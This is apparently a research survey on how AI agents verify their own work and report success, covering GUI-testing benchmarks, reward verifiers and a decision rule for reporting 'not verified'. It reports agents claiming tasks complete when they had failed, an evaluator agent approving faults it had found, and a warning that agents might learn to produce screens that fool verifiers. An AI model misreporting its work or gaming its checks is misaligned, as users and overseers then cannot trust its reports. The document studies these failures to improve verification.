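*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents stopping at similar points. One task recreates an incident at a university computing centre, where a rebuilt server no longer matched its registered identity. Some agents saw that the registration was marked "approved" and stopped without checking the security keys behind it. Across the benchmark, agents passed 91.5% of checks on immediate function, but only 80.9% of checks on whether the repair would last. They passed 38.9% of checks on cleanup, such as closing the incident record, though only two tasks included such checks. The benchmark scored the state of the systems and not the agents' reports, so these figures show how much a report of "service restored" can omit, but not how often agents falsely reported it.

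In Tian and colleagues' benchmark, no method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults on average while they were active. The conditions were severe, with about six faults at a time and fairly cheap models. One agent repaired half of the faults when it had only five to deal with and more time. Tian and colleagues don't report how often the agents falsely marked a fault as resolved, but one of their comparison methods shows how easily this can happen. That method is a fixed script with no AI model. It responds to each type of alert with a set command, such as a restart, and marks the incident resolved if the command succeeds. The script completed 179 actions, and only 4 of them reached a fault that was later repaired.

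## What GUI testing shows about seeing and judging

An alarm can alert a repair agent to a fault, but many software faults set off no alarm, and somebody has to find them by using the program. Testers do this through the graphical user interface (GUI), the windows, buttons and forms on the screen. For example, a form might drop flat numbers from customers' addresses without displaying an error. Before an agent can honestly report that the form works, it has to see whether the flat number is missing and know that it should have been kept.

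### The test oracle problem

A tester compares what the software does with what it should do. Software engineers call the tester's source for the correct behavior a test oracle. It might be a written specification, an earlier version of the program or the tester's own knowledge. The test oracle problem is that testers often have no complete and reliable oracle.

Even with a better view of the screen, an agent may not know what the application's designers intended. *GUITestScape* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feedback form that returns the user to the home screen after submission. The designers of one application intended this, but in another the user should stay on the form, so the same behavior is a navigation fault. The screenshots could look the same in both cases.

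Three other studies from 2026 differ in how much they tell an agent about correct behaviour. *GUITester* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a checklist of common fault types. *WebTestPilot* (Teoh, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a description of what should happen at each step. *GUITAR-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent only the running application and a general instruction to explore it and report defects.

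| Benchmark | Source of the defects | What the agent receives | What counts as a detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUITestBench (January), used to test GUITester | 26 real defects in 12 Android apps, from public GitHub reports | One of 143 ordinary tasks and the checklist | The agent triggers the target defect and reports a fault |
| WebTestPilot's benchmark (February) | 100 defects that the researchers added to four web applications | Steps and expected results in plain language | The agent's check fails at the faulty step |
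| GUITAR-Bench (November) | 95 defects that a language model added to 20 web applications | The application and the general instruction | The agent's report matches an added defect |

### Working around a broken button

Each task in GUITestBench leads an agent past a defect that the instructions don't mention. The best of the ordinary agents, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, found the target defect in 17% of tasks on a single attempt, and GUI-Owl-7B never found it. These are fairly small models, mostly from 2025, specialised for operating screens, so the rates are weak evidence about the strongest current models. The logs are more useful because they show how an agent can run into a defect and still not report it.

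When a button does nothing, agents trained to finish tasks tend to treat it as an obstacle and look for another route. Other agents notice that nothing happened but assume they clicked in the wrong place. In one task, agents had to open the Bitcoin support section of an app called AndrOBD and confirm that it loaded. The button did nothing, but two agents missed the defect and reported the task complete. One of them had tried twice and never checked whether the page had opened.

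GUITester divides the work among four models. A planner adds small tests to the task, such as typing odd characters into a search box, and a second model operates the phone. After each action, a monitor compares the new screen with the expected result. If they differ, the monitor stops that part of the work without diagnosing the cause. A fourth model then reviews the screenshots, with every click marked on them, and classifies the mismatch as a missed click or an app fault.

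With UI-TARS-1.5-7B operating the phone, GUITester found the target defect in 28% of tasks, compared with 17% for the same model alone. The division of labour may not explain all of the improvement, because the other three roles went to larger general-purpose models. GUITester's reports were also hardly more reliable. The published scores imply that when it reported a defect, it was the target defect about 38% of the time, compared with about 37% for UI-TARS alone.

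GUITester raised some false alarms because it checked the screen too soon. In one case, it tried to open an article in the Zillow property app, allowed three seconds for the page to load, saw an unfinished page twice and reported a broken link. A longer wait would probably have prevented this mistake, but it would slow down every test and could make the agent miss faults that appear only briefly.

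Another false alarm occurred in ESPN's sports app. The agent tapped "UFC" and arrived in a section headed "MMA", which the monitor reported as a navigation fault. The section was correct, because UFC is a mixed martial arts competition. The monitor had read the screen correctly but lacked this fact about the sport, so waiting would not have prevented the error.

People who grade such reports also need an oracle. GUITester reported a fault in Pinterest's app because closing a dialog also closed the menu the user had opened it from. Gao and colleagues count this as a defect, but Pinterest may have designed it that way.

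### Turning a specification into checks

A written specification removes much of this guesswork. WebTestPilot starts with a requirement in ordinary language and splits it into steps, each with a starting condition, an action and an expected result. For example, the action might be clicking "Add to Cart", and the expected result might be that the product is in the cart.

A language model then defines named structures for the relevant parts of the page. In the shopping example, a "Product" has a title, a price and a quantity, and a "Cart" contains a list of products. WebTestPilot fills in these structures from the pages before and after the click, then runs a short program. The program checks that the cart contains the new product and all the earlier ones, that the earlier products' prices and quantities haven't changed, and that the subtotal has risen by exactly the new product's price.

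To make this comparison, WebTestPilot must recognise the cart as the same one it saw several steps earlier. It keeps a labelled history of the pages it has seen, so it can look up a price that did not seem important at the time. An agent that keeps only its own summary may have lost that price.

Language models can judge the same screenshot inconsistently, which is a good reason to leave the comparison to a program. Teoh and colleagues showed five language models the same screenshot ten times each, asked whether the shopping cart contained only one item, and got seven different answers. A program that compares two subtotals always gives the same result for the same numbers. It can still be wrong, because a language model writes the program and reads the numbers from the page.

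The researchers modelled their 100 defects on faults in the four applications' own issue trackers, such as missing buttons and filters that do nothing. They left out crashes and purely cosmetic faults. WebTestPilot caught 96% of the defects (its recall), and 96% of its alarms were correct (its precision). PinATA, an earlier testing agent, had a recall of 69% and a precision of 26%. In a separate trial, PinATA completed only 8% of the test sequences and WebTestPilot completed 99%, so some of the difference probably comes from navigation. Of 23 real defects recreated from GitHub reports, WebTestPilot caught 22 and PinATA caught 15.

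These results depend on good instructions. Teoh and colleagues assume that the requirements contain every condition, action and expected result in the right order. In a further trial with GPT-4.1, WebTestPilot completed all the tests with the original descriptions, but only 70% after the researchers removed a tenth of the sentences. Rewriting the descriptions in another style also lowered the rate to 70%, so missing information was not the only difficulty. This trial measured whether the agent completed the steps, not whether it caught defects.

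A specification doesn't reveal anything off the screen, either. WebTestPilot would still pass a new address that the page displayed but the database never stored.

### Confirming a defect by replay

Many applications have no specification detailed enough for such checks, and GUITAR-Bench tests what agents can do without one. The benchmark's correct answers come from comparing each broken application with a working copy.

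Wang and colleagues collected 3,595 fixes for interface faults from 22 open-source projects. A language model condensed a sample of them into 26 fault patterns, such as a button no longer connected to the code behind it. The model edits a working application to introduce one of these patterns, and writes down the correct behaviour, the symptom a user would see and a script of clicks and typing that should reveal the fault.

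An automated system starts a clean copy and a broken copy with the same data and runs the script on both. If the two look identical, it opens other screens, leaves the page and returns, and reloads it, in case the symptom appears later. A vision model then compares the screenshots, and the defect passes only if the model identifies a difference that matches the declared symptom.

The clean copy can serve as the oracle without a general theory of how the application should behave, because the copies differ only in the edit. The vision model can still make mistakes, so two people independently followed the steps for each of the 103 defects that had passed. A third person settled disagreements, and 95 defects were kept.

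A developer could use the same method to compare an application before and after an agent's changes. The replay would show what had changed, but the developer would still have to decide which changes were wanted.

### Reaching, triggering and reporting

Agents in GUITAR-Bench had 300 actions per application and saw only screenshots. An AI judge matched their reports to the added defects and agreed with human reviewers on 58 of 60 sampled decisions. Recall ranged from 6.3% for Doubao-Seed-2.1-Turbo to 72.6% for Claude Opus 5.5 running in Claude Code.

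Wang and colleagues also ran Opus 5.5 in a simpler harness that gave the model its three most recent screenshots, its notes and a list of visited pages. In this harness, the model found 42.1% of the defects. The published percentages give the following counts for the two runs.

| What happened to the 95 defects | Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | Opus 5.5 in the simpler harness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never reached the affected part of the screen | 5 | 15 |
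| It got there but did not trigger the fault | 11 | 15 |
| It triggered the fault but did not report it | 10 | 25 |
| It reported the fault | 69 | 40 |

Reaching the right screen was seldom the main difficulty. In Claude Code, Opus 5.5 found defects that were at least three interactions from the entry page about as often as it found shallower ones. Triggering a fault could be harder, because the agent had to think of what to try. In one application, the "Create" button stopped working whenever the search box contained text. No agent in the simpler harness found faults of this type, usually because the agent never tried the button during a search.

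When an agent triggers a fault and doesn't report it, it may have failed to notice the symptom, or it may have noticed and explained it away. The logs contain examples of both. One agent clicked on a contact called Alex John, landed in a chat with Taylor and typed "Hello Taylor!", apparently without comparing the two names. Another asked a converter for 421 in Roman numerals, got CDXX (420), and wrote that the converter "works normally".

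In a different application, a dialog stayed open after the agent had used it to create an item. The agent saw this but assumed, plausibly but wrongly, that the designers wanted people to create several items in a row. It had no specification to check this against, so it could have described the open dialog and called the result inconclusive.

Agents also report faults that don't exist, but these are harder to count in GUITAR-Bench because the applications had faults of their own besides the ones the researchers added. In Claude Code, 31% of Opus 5.5's reports matched an added defect. When the researchers examined 20 of the unmatched reports, 11 described real faults. If that share held for all the unmatched reports, about seven in ten of the agent's reports would be correct, though 20 is a small sample.

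Most reports from the weaker agents seem to be false alarms. For three models in the simpler harness, at most a tenth of the reports matched an added defect. Wang and colleagues examined 20 unmatched reports from each of these models and found one to four real faults per model.

### What better observation could fix

Letting agents explore longer helps a little. When Wang and colleagues raised the limit from 300 actions to 500, recall rose by 3.2 percentage points for Opus 5.5 in Claude Code and by 10.5 in the simpler harness. At 300 actions, all seven agents in the main comparison missed the same 18 defects.

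A better record of what the agent has already seen may help more. With Claude Code as its harness, Opus 5.5 reported 87% of the faults it triggered, compared with 62% in the simpler harness. Both harnesses supplied the same kind of screenshot, so the difference can't come from a new source of observations. Claude Code has its own planning and memory, which probably make it easier to connect a symptom with an earlier action. But switching to Claude Code raised GLM-5.3-Flash's recall by only 4.3 points and lowered DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's by 3.2, so a model must also be able to use what the harness provides.

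Memory matters most when a fault's symptom appears on a different screen from the action that triggered it. In an imitation cloud-storage console, a user creates a storage folder and sees the correct name in the list, but the activity log on the home page shows another folder's name. To catch this, an agent has to open the log and remember what it created. Even in Claude Code, Opus 5.5 found only half of these faults, though the benchmark contains just eight of them.

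GUITestScape provides evidence on a larger scale, with 508 defects in 61 Android apps. On average, coding agents triggered 86% of the defects but reported 51%. General models without a coding harness triggered 76% and reported 36%. Chen and colleagues read the logs to find out why the coding agents did better. Looking again after a page had loaded stopped these agents from mistaking partly loaded screens for display faults, and repeating an action helped them tell a missed click from a broken button. Both habits improved what the agents observed, but the agents still overlooked some defects when the evidence was in front of them.

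Chen and colleagues then added a verifier to three of the agents, without retraining them. Recall rose from 41% to 71% for the model Seed-1.8 and from 7% to 57% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B. The verifier is designed to compare the agent's screenshots and actions with written criteria for the particular app. Much of the gain may therefore come from having a description of how the app should behave. The researchers derived the criteria from the same bug reports that supplied the defects, and each defect has at least one criterion that applies to it. Few users would have criteria that matched their software's defects so closely.

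Even an agent that has found a fault may not know what correct behaviour would be. Wang and colleagues asked Opus 5.5, running in Claude Code, to repair the 69 defects it had found, and it fixed 67. In one of the two it missed, the report described a "Reserve" button on a booking site that did nothing. The agent made the button scroll to the list of rooms, but in the original application it opened the checkout. The repair was reasonable, and the agent could not have learned from the screen which behaviour the designers had chosen.

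### Anthropic's browser tests

Anthropic's engineers have described similar problems in their own attempts to have Claude build whole applications. Their two accounts are case reports without controls.

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) is about agents that work on one project over many sessions. According to an outside summary of the post, one of the problems was that features were wrongly marked as finished. The remedy was to write test steps for each feature and have the agent carry them out in a browser, as a user would, using the automation tool Puppeteer.

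In the browser tests, Puppeteer did not let the agent easily see alerts that the browser itself displays in a separate box. If a customer-address form used such an alert to announce that a save had failed, the agent could miss the only warning. Better observation can fix this. According to its documentation, Playwright, another browser-automation tool, passes the agent the text of these boxes, such as "Discard unsaved changes?", and lets the agent answer them.

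In March 2026 Anthropic published an engineer's account of a more elaborate setup, in which one agent built an application and a separate evaluator agent used Playwright to click through it. In the first version, the two agents agreed in advance what would count as finished. For one stage of building a program for making video games, they wrote 27 criteria for the level editor alone. The agents were in effect writing their own specification, so anything they both overlooked could go untested.

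The evaluator found faults that the builder had missed. In a later project, a program for composing and recording music, it reported that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the record button switched on and off without capturing sound from the microphone. A screenshot of the lit button would have suggested that recording worked.

For comparison, the engineer also had a single agent build the game program. The characters in its version appeared on the screen but did not respond to the controls, while the larger system's version was playable. The larger system cost more than 20 times as much and also included a planning agent, so the comparison can't isolate the evaluator's contribution.

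Separating the evaluator from the builder was not enough to produce sound judgement. In early runs, the evaluator found real problems, then would "talk itself into deciding they weren't a big deal" and approve the work. Another screenshot would not have helped, because it had already recognised the faults. The engineer read its logs for decisions they disagreed with and rewrote its instructions, and needed several rounds before the grading seemed reasonable. The evaluator's judgements were then closer to the engineer's own, but it still missed faults in features it had not tested thoroughly.

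Claude can't hear, so the evaluator also had no way to listen to the music program's output. The engineer found its feedback less useful on musical taste. With an audio-analysis tool, it could have checked whether the program was producing sound, and perhaps whether the drums kept time. To judge whether the song was good, it would also have needed a standard for what a good song sounds like.

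## Gathering more evidence before judging a task

Anthropic's evaluator found faults in the music program by using it. Several research groups have built verifiers, mainly for training, that do something similar after an agent finishes a task on a desktop or phone. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a score, or reward, for each attempt at a task, and training makes the behaviour behind high scores more likely. If a verifier passes failed attempts, the agent therefore learns to repeat them.

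Older verifiers read the agent's messages or its recorded screenshots, so they could miss a setting or file that never appeared on the screen. Some newer ones can open the setting and check it.

### From the final screen to the live system

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes VAGEN, a verifier that starts with the evidence that takes the least effort to gather and inspects the live system only if it has to. Before it begins, another model condenses the agent's log to one line per step. The summary keeps what was on the screen and what the agent did, and drops the agent's plans and reasoning.

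VAGEN first tries to judge the task from this summary and the final screenshot alone. If they aren't enough, it opens earlier screenshots from the steps that look most relevant. If those aren't enough either, it operates the computer itself by running commands, writing short programs or clicking through the interface. It can stop at any stage, but it has to finish with "success" or "failure" and a confidence of high, medium or low.

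In one run, a user asked an agent to turn on Do Not Disturb on an Ubuntu computer. The agent opened the notification menu and tried to click the switch, but the menu closed. The agent reported success. VAGEN looked at the screenshots from before and after the click, which showed the switch off and then only the desktop. On the live screen, it noticed a notification that Do Not Disturb should have blocked. It opened the menu, found the switch still off, confirmed this with commands and judged the task a failure. The agent could have reopened the menu and seen that the switch was off.

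Cui and colleagues compared VAGEN with other verifiers on 361 desktop tasks from OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of ordinary computer work. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, was both the agent and the judge. Human reviewers' labels served as the correct answers. The counts below are approximate and were calculated from the published percentages.

| Verifier | Evidence | Accuracy | Failures wrongly passed | Successes wrongly rejected |
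|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiRL | Final screenshot | 73.8% | 30 | 64 |
| ZeroGUI | Last 15 screenshots | 83.7% | 31 | 28 |
| ProRe | Summary of the run, then checks of the live system | 87.3% | 24 | 22 |
| VAGEN | Final screenshot, then earlier ones, then the live system | 92.9% | 14 | 11 |

Extra screenshots helped the judge recognise successes, but it still passed about as many failures as before. VAGEN passed about half as many, which lowered the silent error rate from roughly 8% to 4%. The pattern was the same with UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a much weaker agent. One would expect this from Abrich's argument about screenshots.

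The verifiers in the table also had different instructions, so the evidence may not explain the whole difference. In a cleaner test, Cui and colleagues removed only VAGEN's access to the live system. Accuracy fell from 83.1% to 78.5% for the Sonnet agent and from 85.0% to 79.2% for the weaker one. (These figures are lower than those in the table because the benchmark's own scripts supplied the correct answers.) Removing the earlier screenshots instead lowered accuracy by less than three points. Most of the benefit of live access came from using the interface, since removing commands and programs lowered accuracy by about one point or less.

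The agent's own words may not be useful evidence. When Cui and colleagues also gave the screenshot judge the agent's action history and written responses, its accuracy rose by one point for the Sonnet agent and fell by 1.4 points for the weaker one. They suggest that the weaker agent's mistaken descriptions misled the judge. The differences are small, but Advani's judges also gave too much weight to what agents wrote.

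### Learning which checks to make

Access to the live system does little for a verifier that can't find the relevant evidence. In *Learning Proactive Verification for Reliable GUI Agent Rewards*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran VAGEN with a small, 4-billion-parameter model. Its verdicts agreed with the benchmark's answers on 65.3% of desktop runs, compared with 71.5% when the same model only looked at recorded screenshots.

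They then trained a model of that size to choose its checks. The result, VeriCUA-4B, is unrelated to the VeriCUA of Sun and colleagues. It consists of a Judge, which is trained, and a Probe, a separate model that operates the interface and stays unchanged. The Judge reads the task, the agent's actions and the latest screenshots. It writes three to five conditions for success and marks each one satisfied, violated or unresolved. It judges the task a failure if any condition is violated and a success if all are satisfied. Otherwise, it sends the unresolved conditions to the Probe, which looks for evidence and returns screenshots. The Probe can do this twice, with up to 15 actions each time.

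A good check can be much shorter than the task. One agent had to add speaking notes to every slide in a presentation. GPT-5.4, given the same instructions as VeriCUA-4B but not its training, asked the Probe to compare the slides one by one and never reached a verdict. VeriCUA-4B asked the Probe to look for a slide without notes, because one such slide was enough to prove that the agent had failed.

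It also helps to say where the evidence is. To find out whether an agent had disabled a presentation feature called Presenter Console, VeriCUA-4B generated a check that named the setting and the menu that contains it, and the Probe found the setting in two steps. When a check named only the setting, the Probe searched for nine steps and didn't find it.

The Judge first learned from about 1,270 examples by a larger model, Kimi-K2.6, whose verdicts had been correct. It then practised on new runs and received these rewards:

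| Final verdict | Used the Probe? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | No | +1.0 |
| Correct | Yes | +0.7 |
| Wrong | Yes | −0.3 |
| Wrong | No | −0.7 |
| Uncertain or unreadable | Either | −1.0 |

These numbers determine how much doubt justifies a check. If the Judge has a probability *p* of being right without the Probe, an immediate verdict earns 1.7*p* − 0.7 on average. A check that is certain to reveal the answer earns 0.7. The two are equal when *p* is about 0.82, so a Judge that is 90% sure earns more on average by skipping even a perfect check. This is reasonable in training, where one wrong reward among thousands matters little, but it would be a poor rule for an employee about to post a passport to the new address.

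The rewards also discourage abstention. The penalty is at most 0.7 for a wrong guess and 1.0 for a final "uncertain", so the Judge always scores higher by guessing. Answering "uncertain" is useful only for requesting another check.

Wang, Lu and colleagues examined 33 OSWorld cases in which the fact that decides the outcome is missing from the recorded run but can still be found through the interface. When VeriCUA-4B chose the checks, 61.9% of the Probe's actions sought evidence directly relevant to the task, compared with 47.6% when GPT-5.4 chose them. Aimless scrolling and waiting made up 5.5% of actions with VeriCUA-4B, compared with 16.2% with GPT-5.4. Dead ends were only slightly less common, at 21.7% compared with 25.4%. These figures measure how well each verifier searched, not how often it reached the right verdict in those 33 cases.

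Better searching made almost no difference to accuracy across the test's 414 desktop runs. VeriCUA-4B matched the benchmark's answers 82.0% of the time and GPT-5.4 81.9%. Although VeriCUA-4B was trained only on desktop tasks, it led clearly on phone tasks (77.5% to 64.0%) and by less on websites (62.8% to 58.5%), where it was still wrong about more than a third of the runs. The scoring may also make VeriCUA-4B look better than it is. The benchmark's answer is always success or failure, so a final "uncertain" counts as an error, and only VeriCUA-4B had learned to avoid that verdict.

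The number of checks mattered more on the desktop tasks. Without the Probe, VeriCUA-4B's agreement was 74.1%. Allowing two rounds of checks raised it to 82.0%, and most of the gain came from the first round. A Probe with 4 billion parameters did as well as one with 35 billion, which suggests that choosing a check is harder than carrying it out.

### Evidence of a change

In *OS-Themis*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to get more evidence from the recording without touching the live system. One model selects the steps that matter, about seven per task on average. A second compares the screenshots from before and after each of these steps and labels the step "success", "failure" or "uncertain". A third, the reviewer, checks for gaps in the evidence, such as a missing click on Save, and can request further comparisons. A final judge decides whether the agent completed the task.

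In one run, the task was to add "Hello, World!" to the top of a note. The agent typed "Hello, world!" with a lowercase "w", never saved the file and declared the task complete. The step-by-step comparison marked every step as passed and the capitalisation as correct. The reviewer pointed out the lowercase letter and the missing save, and the final judge correctly judged the run a failure.

Li and colleagues tested the system on 1,409 runs from computers, phones and websites. With its strongest model, adding the reviewer raised accuracy only slightly, from 86.9% to 88.0%, but changed the mix of errors considerably. Judging by the published percentages, the reviewer cut the number of failures wrongly passed from about 103 to 45, but raised the number of successes wrongly rejected from about 81 to 124. Li and colleagues chose this trade because passing a failure does more damage in training.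 An employee who wants to avoid silent errors might choose it too, though it would mean more unnecessary checking.

The models can output "uncertain" for a step or the whole task, but the reward is always 1 or 0, so it doesn't convey that uncertainty to the agent in training.

*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes TaskVM, a system that checks an agent's work before marking a task complete. The user specifies what should change and what must stay the same. To postpone a project briefing by a day, for example, an agent should change the calendar entry and the team announcement but leave a flight booking alone. After the agent acts, a separate verifier takes fresh screenshots and checks them for visible evidence that the requested change happened and that the protected fields still show their old values. If the task were to change a delivery address, the verifier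 could require a new delivery address and an unchanged billing address.

OS-Themis and TaskVM differ on how to judge a task that was done before the agent started. Suppose a colleague had already entered a customer's new address. OS-Themis's instructions allow it to count the task as completed if the agent recognises that nothing remains to be done. TaskVM requires evidence that the agent made a change, so that it can't claim credit for existing data. The first rule suits a report about the state of the record, and the second suits a report about what the agent did. In this example, the evidence supports "The record shows the new address", but not "I updated the address."

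On 36 tasks, TaskVM met every requirement in 21, compared with 18 for an agent that worked directly from screenshots and 17 for one that planned first. The three-task lead is small, and TaskVM's checks may not explain it, because TaskVM also reads the screen and organises the work differently. The other agents' failures are more informative than the scores. The direct agent often stopped before a website had stored its update, and the planning agent changed neighbouring fields. TaskVM's checks target both mistakes.

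### The limits of inspection

Inspecting a system can change it. A verifier that opens an unread email to check its contents marks it as read, a kind of side effect that made some of Yin and colleagues' agents fail. Wang, Lu and colleagues therefore record the correct outcome before the Probe begins, but a second round of checks still starts from whatever state the first one left behind. VeriCUA-4B gets only one attempt at each finished task in training because its checks can change the state, and repeating the agent's actions may not recreate it. Even when two screens look identical, the underlying data can differ.

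Most of the protection against damage comes from instructions. The Probe's prompt forbids it to save, edit or delete anything, but also contains the computer's password for commands that need administrator rights. To restrict VAGEN to reading, Cui and colleagues relied on its prompt and a second model. VAGEN did only slightly worse without the restriction, so it probably didn't disturb important evidence often. Both verifiers ran on test machines. For real machines, Cui and colleagues recommend an isolated environment with limited permissions, because a verifier that can run commands could delete files or expose private data.

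Often the evidence that would settle whether a task succeeded isn't available. TaskVM deliberately uses only what a person could see on the screen. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a booking page with a new date doesn't prove that the airline has processed a refund. Their system can also miss pop-ups that vanish within a second, and it has to hand over to a person when a website asks users to prove they are human. A verifier without permission to open customer records is no better able to confirm an address change than the agent that made it.

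Checking also takes time. VAGEN needed about 17 steps to check a run, while the agent needed about 29 to perform the task. TaskVM took 2.2 times as long as the direct agent, though verification accounts for only part of the extra time. OS-Themis took about two minutes and 14 model calls per run. Li and colleagues consider this minor because collecting a batch of training runs takes nearly an hour and checking can happen at the same time, but a user waiting for a single address change would notice the delay.

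A verifier can share the agent's mistakes. Every part of TaskVM uses the same model, GPT-5.6-sol, and Yang and colleagues warn that the agent's and verifier's errors may coincide even though the verifier can't see the agent's reasoning. If both misread "billing" as "delivery", the verifier will confirm the wrong change. Using another company's model as the verifier is one precaution, but it did not improve VAGEN's overall accuracy. Measured against the benchmark's scripts, the verifier's accuracy was 83.1% when Sonnet 4.5 judged its own runs, 82.0% when Gemini 3 Flash judged them and 80.9% when Doubao-Seed-1.8 did. A few misunderstandings shared by the agent and verifier might not show up in these overall figures.

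VeriCUA-4B's Probe and Judge are not fully independent either. The Judge's instructions tell it to accept the Probe's assessment unless a screenshot clearly contradicts it, and not to return to "uncertain" merely because the evidence is "limited, indirect, or ambiguous".

The benchmarks' answers also contain errors. Cui and colleagues had two people review every run that OSWorld-Verified's scripts had marked as failed, and both judged 34 of these runs, about 9% of the 361 tasks, to be successes. One script rejected a change of browser language because the agent had used commands instead of the settings menu. Another rejected a photograph named "Mount Huashan.jpg" because its list of acceptable names contained only "Huashan Mountain.jpg" and similar variants. A check of the runs that the scripts had passed found no errors.

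Correcting the labels raised VAGEN's measured accuracy from 83.1% to 92.9%, an increase larger than the gap between VAGEN and ProRe. Wang, Lu and colleagues treated scripts' verdicts as the correct answers in both training and testing. VeriCUA-4B may therefore be more accurate than the measured 82.0%, or it may have learned some of the scripts' mistakes. They also kept only test runs that ended the same way in six repetitions, which excludes the erratic behaviour that makes real software hard to check.

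### Accurate verdicts and honest reports

A verifier can judge an agent's work accurately without making the agent any more honest. In the Do Not Disturb run, VAGEN's verdict would give the agent a reward of 0. The agent would have received the same reward if it had written, "I clicked the switch, but the menu closed and I can't tell whether it worked." Training on such rewards encourages an agent to complete more tasks but doesn't directly encourage it to admit when it has failed.

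An agent that completes more tasks has fewer failures to misreport. Training with VAGEN's verdicts raised the success rate of UI-TARS-1.5-7B on OSWorld-Verified from 22.4% to 34.3%. *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026) describes another verifier that checks files, application settings and the interface, and an agent trained with its verdicts reached 34.0% on OSWorld. Both agents still failed about two-thirds of their tasks, and neither result shows what they told the user about those failures. Li and colleagues warn that an agent trained this way might learn to produce screens that fool the verifier.

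A company could instead show the user the verifier's verdict and disregard the agent's report. How far to trust a pass then depends on the agent as well as the verifier. Cui and colleagues give a formula for the share of passes that are correct, where *p* is the agent's success rate and *a* is the verifier's accuracy, assumed to be the same for successes and failures:

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*))

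If a verifier is right 90% of the time and the agent succeeds at 80% of its tasks, about 97% of the tasks reported as verified have succeeded. If the agent succeeds at only 20%, that share falls to 69%.

None of these studies tests whether an agent reports more truthfully when given the verifier's findings. In one OS-Themis experiment, agents retried phone tasks after a verdict of failure, for up to three attempts in total. This raised two models' success rates by 5.8 and 8.6 percentage points, but the experiment did not examine what the agents claimed about the tasks.

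TaskVM comes closer, because its verifier can stop the system from reporting success. In a trial with 14 people who invented their own tasks, some asked for videos that didn't exist in the simulated apps. According to Yang and colleagues, the system reported that it couldn't find the videos and did not substitute something similar. The researchers did not count how often the system's reports were true.

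In an earlier experiment, 37 people supervised replayed runs through TaskVM and through an ordinary chat window. Their average trust in the agent was 5.5 out of 7 with TaskVM and 4.4 with the chat window, although the recorded agent was equally competent in both. They also answered 85% of questions about what the agent had changed correctly with TaskVM, compared with 73% with the chat window. But only eight people answered these questions in both conditions, and among them the difference was not statistically reliable. The evidence that TaskVM increased trust is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it improved people's understanding of what the agent had done.

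## When an agent should report "not verified"

However good its evidence, an agent must choose whether to report success, look further, or write "not verified". The best choice depends on how likely it is that the task succeeded and how much harm a false report would do.

### The claim threshold

Suppose a correct report of success is worth 1 to the user, a false one costs *L*, and "not verified" is worth 0. If the probability of success is *p*, a claim of success is worth, on average,

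*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*), that is, when the odds of success are better than *L* to 1. The rule goes back to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on when a recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it.

An employee who is about to post a passport to a customer's new address might consider a false report 19 times as harmful as a correct one is useful, which puts the threshold at 0.95. In the invented example from earlier, the "Saved" message raised the probability of success to only 0.93. Claiming success would lose, on average, about 0.41 times the value of a correct report, so the agent does better to report "not verified".

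Reopening the record to check is better than abstaining immediately. Of the 852 saves that produce the message, the reopened record shows the new address after about 784 successes and, on average, 0.6 failures. If the agent claims success in those cases and abstains in the others, the average result is (784 − 19 × 0.6)/852, or about 0.91, compared with 0 for abstaining immediately. The agent should check if the drawbacks of doing so are smaller than that gain, and reopening a page usually takes only a few seconds.

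The value of the same read-back changes with the stakes.

| Cost of a false claim (*L*) | Threshold | Best choice after "Saved" if the agent can't look | Value of the read-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Claim success | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.80 | Claim success | 0.27 |
| 19 | 0.95 | Abstain | 0.91 |
| 99 | 0.99 | Abstain | 0.85 |
| 1,999 | 0.9995 | Abstain | 0 |

When a mistake does little harm, the agent does nearly as well by trusting the message. In the last row, the read-back isn't strong enough to justify a claim, because it raises the odds of success to only about 1,307 to 1. The agent would need another independent check.

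Sometimes an agent can only report "not verified". Its account may not have access to customer records, or checking may cause harm, such as marking an unread email as read. The only available check may also reveal nothing new. If the browser always loads the reopened page from its stored copy, the read-back is worth nothing, but if this happens after only six of the 60 misleading messages, the read-back is still worth about 0.77.

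Coding agents often rely on checks that are weaker than they seem. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build software in stages, only 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent's own test passing also passed the hidden tests. In a comparison of similar stages, the hidden tests passed 52.9% of the time after the agent's own test had passed and 47.9% after it had failed, so the agent's test was a weak predictor of the hidden result.

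Passing better tests is stronger evidence that a patch is correct. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 runs by the model Qwen3.6-27B. When the agent's first passing test run included the file that held the hidden tests, the patch was correct 72% of the time, or odds of about 2.6 to 1. At those odds, reporting "the bug is fixed" is justified only if the harm from a false claim is less than 2.6 times the benefit of a correct one. The agent can accurately report "the tests I ran passed" regardless of how harmful a false claim would be.

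The rule overstates the value of abstaining, because someone else usually has to check after an agent reports "not verified". If that check carries a penalty of *c*, the threshold falls to (*L* − *c*)/(1 + *L*). With *L* at 19 and *c* at 1, the threshold is 0.90, low enough that an agent that can't check the result itself should report success after seeing "Saved". An agent rarely knows *L* or *c*, which is another reason for its report to include what it saw.

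### Confidence that runs too high

The rule also assumes that the agent's probabilities are right. Suppose an agent is 97% sure in cases where it succeeds only 77% of the time. With *L* at 19, it will claim success and lose about 3.6 per claim on average. Most measurements from 2026 show that agents are poorly calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence doesn't match how often they are right.

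Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 difficult coding tasks. A second copy of each model then read the finished patch and estimated the probability that it worked. This copy could not change anything or see test results.

| Model | Average estimate | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
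| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

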